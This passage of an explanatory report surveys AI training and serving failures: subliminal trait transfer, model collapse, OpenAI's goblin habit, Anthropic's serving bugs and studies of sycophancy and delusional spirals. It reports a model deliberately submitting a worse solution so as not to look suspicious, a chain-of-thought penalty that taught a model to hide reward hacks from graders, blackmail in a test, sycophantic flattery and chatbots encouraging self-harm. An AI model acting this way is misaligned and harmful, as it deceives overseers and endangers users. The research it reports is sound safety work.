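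The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It depends on the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. A short calculation gives an idea of why. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + **d**, where the small change **d** gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about **Jd**, where the matrix **J** records how each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

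η**J**ᵀ**Jd**,

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

**d** · (η**J**ᵀ**Jd**) = η‖**Jd**‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ, whatever the input is about. If the two models started from different weights, **d** would not be small and the argument would fail. The calculation is only a rough guide to the cat experiment, where a prompt gave the teacher its trait and the student saw particular numbers rather than the teacher's exact outputs.

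The student does not always end up with the teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's preferences for red and scarlet eventually grew more than its preference for vermilion.

It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The paper tests this on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its own.

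Traits can also pass between models in ordinary development. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied versions of Google's Gemini trained on another model's answers. These versions sometimes confused the date, expressed negative emotions or resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing training examples that showed such traits often worked surprisingly badly. For date confusion and blackmail, the researchers found small sets of prompts where having a different model answer them removed the trait, but deleting them did not. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they discuss, and they do not know which features of the answers carry the traits.

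People also pick up opinions and habits from their teachers, but through what they see and hear. A person would not become fond of cats by copying out a list of numbers written by someone who likes them. Neither the trigger for this failure nor its apparent cause, shared starting weights, has a close human counterpart. Someone who inspects the data for signs of the trait may find nothing.

### Model collapse

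Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can also lose variety and accuracy, which is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage, in which rare things disappear from the output, and a late stage, in which the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

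The main cause is that every sample is finite. If a word makes up 1 in 10,000 words and a model generates 1,000 words for its successor, the word has about a 90% chance of not appearing. If it is missing, a successor trained only on those words cannot learn it. A model may also be too simple to represent the data, or its training may fit the data imperfectly, and these errors can build up over generations.

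A bell curve shows how the loss builds up. Take 100 samples from a curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood method estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the expected estimate for *n* samples as

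σ² × (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

A standard correction removes this average shrinkage, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still tends to zero. The average stays constant only because a few runs end up with very wide curves. For example, if each generation multiplied the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average would not change, but one increase and one decrease would leave only 75% of the original variance. With the corrected method and 100 samples per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations.

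The process can be slow. Suresh and colleagues find that a bell curve takes roughly as many generations to collapse as there are samples in each. If a word appears λ times in the original data, the chance that it survives *k* generations is at least

1 − exp(−λ/*k*).

This guarantees a word that appears ten times at least an 86% chance of surviving five generations, but only about a 10% chance of surviving 100. Common words last much longer.

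Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model, further on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The generated text contained many repeated phrases, so the researchers penalised repetition to check whether it was causing the decline, but the later models did even worse.

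When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the retained data may not be the only reason.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that model collapse comes from throwing old data away. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The models became worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers added that output to the original stories and all earlier output. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic text still became worse, though more slowly, so the growing amount of data did not explain the difference.

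For a simple linear model, the mathematics gives the same ordering. Taking the error after one generation as 1, the error grows as follows:

| Data used in generation *n* | Size of the error | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output | *n* | 100 |
| Only the latest output, but *n* times as much | about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* | about 5.2 |
| Original data and all later output | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² | at most about 1.6 |

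Keeping old data also protects the bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if the process starts with 100 real samples and discards nothing, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, even if all later samples are synthetic. The fitted curve can still settle slightly away from the true one. For it to converge on the true curve, new real data must keep arriving so that

Σ (share of the new batch that is real) × (new batch / all data so far)

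grows without limit. Any fixed share of real data is enough in the long run, even if the training program cannot tell which samples are real. But the long run may be very long. If every batch is the same size and 1% real, the sum reaches only about 0.13 after a million rounds. Turgeman and Tirer find that the estimate of the curve's centre improves more slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic, which gives developers a reason to filter out synthetic data even where it would not cause collapse.

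Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study that found collapse even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that argues that accumulating data only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the dispute is about definitions. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that grow without limit as collapse, so a model can lose quality without collapsing. In their experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved broad features such as gender, but details such as glasses tended to disappear.

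The pattern resembles a story that tends to lose its unusual details as people retell it. People can often check the story by going back to a witness or looking for themselves, but a model has access to the original data only if its developers keep it in the training data.

### Dishonest behaviour without a human motive

Unlike model collapse, some of these failures look like human misconduct. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A person who did this would probably be trying to avoid punishment or protect a reputation, but a scoring system that rewards plausible-looking answers might be enough to encourage it in a model.

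The main lesson of these experiments for threat models is that causes that would not affect a person can produce behaviour that looks like human deceit. Investigators using a human-style threat model may therefore describe the danger correctly but look for the wrong cause. In Engels and Nanda's study, for example, looking for a motive would not have explained the blackmail, and removing examples of it from the training data did not reliably stop it. The researchers had to change which model had written the answers.

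Safety tests based on human-style threat models could also give false reassurance. A model that seeks high scores may behave well in a test because it predicts that the test rewards good behaviour. It doesn't need a long-term plan to do this, so a search for hidden long-term goals might find nothing.

The experiments do not rule out scheming, however. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from those that seek it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The second kind would be scheming if it hid that goal from its developers. Their method cannot distinguish the two, because both follow the grader when one is present. Without a grader, the first kind has no clear target, so its behaviour is hard to predict, while the second no longer has a reason to cooperate.

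## Developers' reports of training and serving faults

Flawed rewards also affect the models that companies train for the public, and a well-trained model can still fail because of faults in the software that runs it. Most of what outsiders know about these faults comes from the companies, which can search their training data, compare the scores of thousands of answers and count words across users' conversations. This often lets them trace a fault to a cause that outsiders could not have found.

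Companies also choose which faults to write about. In one such account, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. Companies have more reason to explain a fault that users have already noticed, as when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. A published account is good evidence that a fault occurred and reasonable evidence of its cause, though outsiders can rarely check the data. It is weak evidence of how common such faults are.

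### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are clear increases, but OpenAI does not give the rates before the launch, so readers cannot tell how often the words appeared.

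The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The personality came from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, which asked for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Compared with all other responses, the number of mentions per response was

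(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times as high.

The prompt explains some of this difference, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them. The words themselves may not have caused the higher scores, since answers containing them may also have been more playful in other ways. Scoring the same answer with and without the word would have settled this. Either way, training would have made the words more common.

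The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The absolute increases would have been very different. For example, if one in 100 Nerdy responses and one in 7,800 others mentioned a goblin, doubling both rates would give one in 50 and one in 3,900. The other responses still contained a third of all goblin mentions because they were 39 times as numerous.

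OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

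In model collapse, training on a model's own output tends to remove rare words. Here a reward had first made a rare word more common, so reusing the output could spread it. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with reused output spreading the habit, but OpenAI does not report training a model without the reused examples to see whether the habit would disappear.

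OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. The habit remained in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

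ChatGPT's habit has a close human counterpart in the pet phrase. Someone whose friends laugh at a joke about goblins may repeat it, then start making it in other company, often without noticing. The trigger and cause are similar, because approval strengthens a habit that then spreads beyond the setting where it was welcome. The pattern is less similar, because a pet phrase mostly stays with one speaker, and friends can point it out, whereas ChatGPT's habit appeared across a huge number of conversations and probably passed to a later model through its training data.

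### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can look for signs of cheating in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common over the course of training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model was probably cheating more, but a developer who counted only hacking-related words would have concluded that it was cheating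 less.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That drop is much smaller than 61%, so the model may also have described the hacks it still mentioned in fewer or vaguer words.

Penalising a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can train it to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them, even if it has no intention to hide them. An employee who kept cutting corners after a reprimand, but stopped writing about it, would by contrast probably be hiding something. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, or 0.5 after the penalty if the reasoning mentions it, and an honest attempt that fails earns 0. Training would then favour silent shortcuts most, but would still favour open shortcuts over honest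 failure.

Google has some direct evidence that the penalty was the cause. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. This doesn't show whether the penalized model learned only to avoid certain words or learned to keep evidence from whoever grades it. The second would be more worrying, because the model might then also hide other kinds of evidence. Researchers could try to distinguish these by changing what a model treats as true about who reads its reasoning, much as Højmark and colleagues did with graders' preferences.

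Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises similar accidents at Anthropic. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning the model's written reasoning.) It warns that if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start training later models, the later models could partly inherit the misleading style, much as GPT-5.5 seems to have inherited the goblins. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on reading such reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

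The trigger for this failure has a strong human counterpart. Staff who fear punishment for admitting mistakes may stop admitting them without making fewer, which is why some airlines and hospitals let staff report their own errors without blame. The causes are less alike, because a person usually expects the punishment and decides to keep quiet, while the only known cause in the model is a penalty that made some kinds of text less likely. People can also learn to avoid a subject without deciding to, so the difference may be one of degree.

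The pattern is familiar enough for the human safeguard of blame-free reporting to carry over. Google's policy of not penalising reasoning is essentially a form of it. But when a person keeps quiet, investigators can interview colleagues and look for witnesses. With a model, they have to examine its actions or activations, which are often harder to interpret than a written admission.

### Wrong characters from unchanged weights

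In August 2025, some people who wrote to Anthropic's Claude models in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces these and other poor answers to three faults in the software and servers that run the models, whose weights had not changed.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system spread requests among servers, and two days later the share of requests going to the wrong servers reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so a user could get several poor answers in a row. About 30% of users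 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

The second fault produced the foreign characters. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Those servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or tokens that caused syntax errors in programs.

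The third fault affected the choice of the next token. The software normally keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to account for perhaps 99% of the total probability, and picks one of them at random. To save time, it found these tokens with an approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain models and workloads and could drop the most probable token. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 97%, "Lyon" 2% and everything else 1%. If the method drops "Paris", the software will pick "Lyon" about two-thirds of the time, even though the model's weights strongly favour the right answer.

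A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had solved the original problem, which came from parts of the software calculating at different levels of precision. The fault then came and went depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

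Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. The company's account changed during the investigation. On 9 September the page listed two faults as resolved, and three days later Anthropic added another affected model to the second. The final account described three faults.

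InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who noticed from what Anthropic published that its test for the third fault printed its results without checking them automatically. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

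### Lost reasoning in Claude Code

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, when users reported that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, this time in the product built around the models. On 4 March, the company had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 16 April, it told the models to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in most final answers. Weeks of testing had found no problem with the length limit, but two models later scored 3% lower with it on one test in a broader set.

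The remaining cause was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it later. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to edit files and run programs, but without the record of why it had chosen those actions, and users noticed it had become forgetful and repetitive.

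The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Comparisons with brain injury

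The two changes that Anthropic made on purpose have human counterparts, since people also do worse work when someone rushes them or makes them leave out detail. The serving faults and the deletion bug are more like the effects of a brain injury. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may know what they want to say but produce the wrong word. Some bilingual people with aphasia switch languages without meaning to. The deletion bug resembles amnesia, in which a person may start a task and then forget the reason for it. Many people with amnesia rely on written notes, but the bug in Claude Code deleted the notes.

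A server setting or an attempt to save computing time triggered these faults, and neither would affect a person's speech. The causes resemble a brain injury only broadly, in that they interfere with otherwise intact abilities. An injury damages the brain itself, but Anthropic's faults did not change the models' weights. Correcting the software was enough to restore the models, whereas a patient may need months of therapy and never fully recover.

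Unlike strokes, which happen to people separately, a serving fault can affect many requests at once. One routing fault affected nearly a sixth of all requests to Sonnet 4 within an hour. Serving faults also differ from failures that come from a model's weights, such as the car wash mistake, which many models repeated however often Wunderlich asked. When the fault is in a particular group of servers, the same model running elsewhere can give a sound second opinion. For example, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service.

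## Studies of sycophantic chatbots and their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It is harder to notice in a single answer than a stray Thai character, and users often like it. The harm depends partly on how people react, so researchers have to study users as well as models.

### Why training on preferences favours agreement

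To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict these choices, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement earns a higher reward.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether people favored sycophantic answers in Anthropic's preference data. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds that people preferred an answer, with the other features held constant. Matching the user's beliefs raised the odds somewhat, but truthfulness also raised them, so people were not simply rewarding flattery.

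According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are more common among its high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. Soubki and colleagues' covariance formula describes this process for any trait.

Later work suggests that the pressure toward validation is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

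Removing flattering examples from the training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became sycophantic after training on pairs of answers with no obvious sycophancy in them. Agreement was slightly less common in the preferred answers (5.93%) than in the rejected ones (6.41%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. As in subliminal learning, the effect depended on which models had written the answers.

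### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

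Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer does, 0.69 to 0.68.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, much the same kind of signal as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first post about the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

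The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements look good.

### How often models side with users

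In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 models and people explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took a side. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

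The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This selection sets the human rate at 0%, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between models and a typical person, who would sometimes disagree with the forum. Strangers on the internet may also be harsher than the friends people would otherwise ask.

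Models do not seem to be getting steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 54 models from eight companies with 60 standard opening messages and found no clear trend over time.

### Experiments on users' judgment

Cheng and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale of 1 to 7, when the reply was sycophantic:

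| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not protect their judgment.

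These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found smaller effects. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

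The main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also became more inclined, relative to the neutral group, to ask the chatbot for advice instead of friends and family. They did not spend less time with others or feel more certain of their views.

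Political opinions may be more open to influence. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people and concluded that sycophantic chatbots can make attitudes more extreme. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that study, but models deliberately made more sycophantic sometimes did.

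Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment provides the strongest evidence against a general harm. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean, the chatbot should have widened the gap between those who leaned one way and those who leaned the other.

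The chatbot was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that did not. Yet the gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. A second version, told to be more sycophantic, narrowed the gap less but did not widen it compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to useful information that the answers also contained. On questions with a correct answer, the standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

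Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of question asked. Few people have much pride invested in how to estimate a tax bill, and a chatbot can supply facts they lack. When someone asks about a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add. Findings on which chatbots people prefer also differed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots on personal problems, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

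### How a sycophancy loop works

A short experiment cannot show what happens when agreement builds on itself over hundreds of messages. In a sycophancy loop, a model's agreement strengthens a user's belief, which in turn draws more agreement:

1. The user mentions a suspicion.
2. The chatbot replies with something that supports it.
3. The user treats the reply as independent evidence and becomes more confident.
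4. The user then voices the suspicion more often, and the chatbot supports it again.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed that this can mislead even a perfectly rational user who trusts the chatbot to be impartial. They imagine someone who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. Each relevant news item points towards danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. An alarming item therefore multiplies the user's odds of danger by

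(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5,

and a reassuring item divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a surplus of 12 alarming items is enough to make the user 99% sure of danger, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

In each round the chatbot sees two items and passes on one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so 100 rounds bring about 40 alarming items and 60 reassuring ones, and the user learns the truth. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies passes on an alarming item whenever it has one and the user has voiced the suspicion. The chance that at least one of the two items is alarming is

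1 − (3/5)² = 0.64.

If the user voices the suspicion every time, 100 rounds produce about 64 alarming items and 36 reassuring ones. That surplus of 28 is far more than the 12 needed for near-certainty, even though every item is true.

The user wrongly treats the items as a random sample. The chatbot would find an alarming item 84% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 64% of the time if they were safe. Hearing one should therefore multiply the odds that vaccines are dangerous by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. If the chatbot also invents items whenever it needs them, its agreement should not change the odds at all.

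In the full model, the user voices each view with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and the chatbot supports whichever view she voices. With the truthful chatbot and these numbers, the tipping point is about 71% confidence in the false view. Below that, the replies on average move her towards the truth, and above it they move her further into error. Three alarming items in a row would raise her confidence in the false view from 50% to 77%.

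Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Simulated users almost never became 99% sure of a false belief when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it always flattered them and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but did not eliminate it.

Warning users had a similar effect. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic it was were much harder to mislead. They could detect very frequent flattery, but moderate flattery still misled some of them. For warned users, selective truths were more dangerous than inventions because they were harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues mention two men in widely reported cases who came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

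The model shows that a loop is possible but does not estimate how often one occurs. The user in the model cannot consult friends, newspapers or a doctor, and the researchers chose the probabilities for illustration.

### Chat logs from people who developed delusions

In a delusional spiral, a person becomes increasingly sure of an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 users who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

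The researchers used a language model to label all 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest too within the next three messages. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

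Without logs from similar users who stayed well, it is hard to know how unusual these conversations were. The count of sycophantic messages also includes summaries of what the user had just said, which a good listener might offer.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses these conversations to study who influenced whom. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one without influence from chatbot to user. A sycophancy loop would produce this result, but the better fit does not establish cause. A person whose illness is getting worse for other reasons may write longer and stranger messages, which draw stranger replies.

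Researchers cannot tell from the logs whether these people would have developed delusions without a chatbot. The logs came from volunteers, with no official diagnoses and often without the user's full history. Researchers could not ethically settle the question by trying to induce delusions in randomly chosen people. They also cannot tell from the logs how common such cases are, since people who were not harmed had no reason to send in their conversations.

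*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users' chatbot logs and had newer models write the next reply. GPT-4o gave replies with delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely gave delusional replies but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

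When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short safety test may therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for its heaviest users. The replays are limited because each new reply followed the original conversation rather than the tested model's earlier replies. A model that answered more soberly from the start might have prevented the later messages.

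### Conversations between copies of a model

Conversations can also drift when no person is involved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's tests, described conversations in which two copies of the model talked freely. *Claude 4* reports that 90% to 100% of these conversations ended in what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, with lavish thanks, abstract spiritual language and emojis. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, according to a passage quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*

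A feedback loop could plausibly explain the drift. If each reply made a theme 10% stronger than the last, the theme would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. Two copies of a model have the same leanings, so neither is likely to counter the drift. However, nobody has shown that sycophancy causes it, and a shared tendency to bring up certain subjects could also produce it.

The theme varies between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports a later test with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself, and Opus 4.6 about whether it was merely performing. The most common theme may be harmless in one model but not in the next.

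### Flatterers, courtiers and shared delusions

Sycophancy has closer human counterparts than most of the failures described so far. Chandra and colleagues cite King Lear, subordinates who tell their boss only what the boss wants to hear, and teenage friends who make each other more anxious by repeatedly validating each other's worries. Psychiatrists have long described delusions that two people come to share. The trigger is also similar. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, flattery distorted people's judgment equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

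Human flattery and chatbot sycophancy have partly similar causes. A courtier flatters because the king rewards it, and a chatbot's training rewards answers that users like. But a courtier usually knows he is flattering and may stop when the king is about to make a disastrous decision, whereas a chatbot can learn to agree without any plan to gain favour. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot only supports whatever the user says next and does not aim to convince her of anything.

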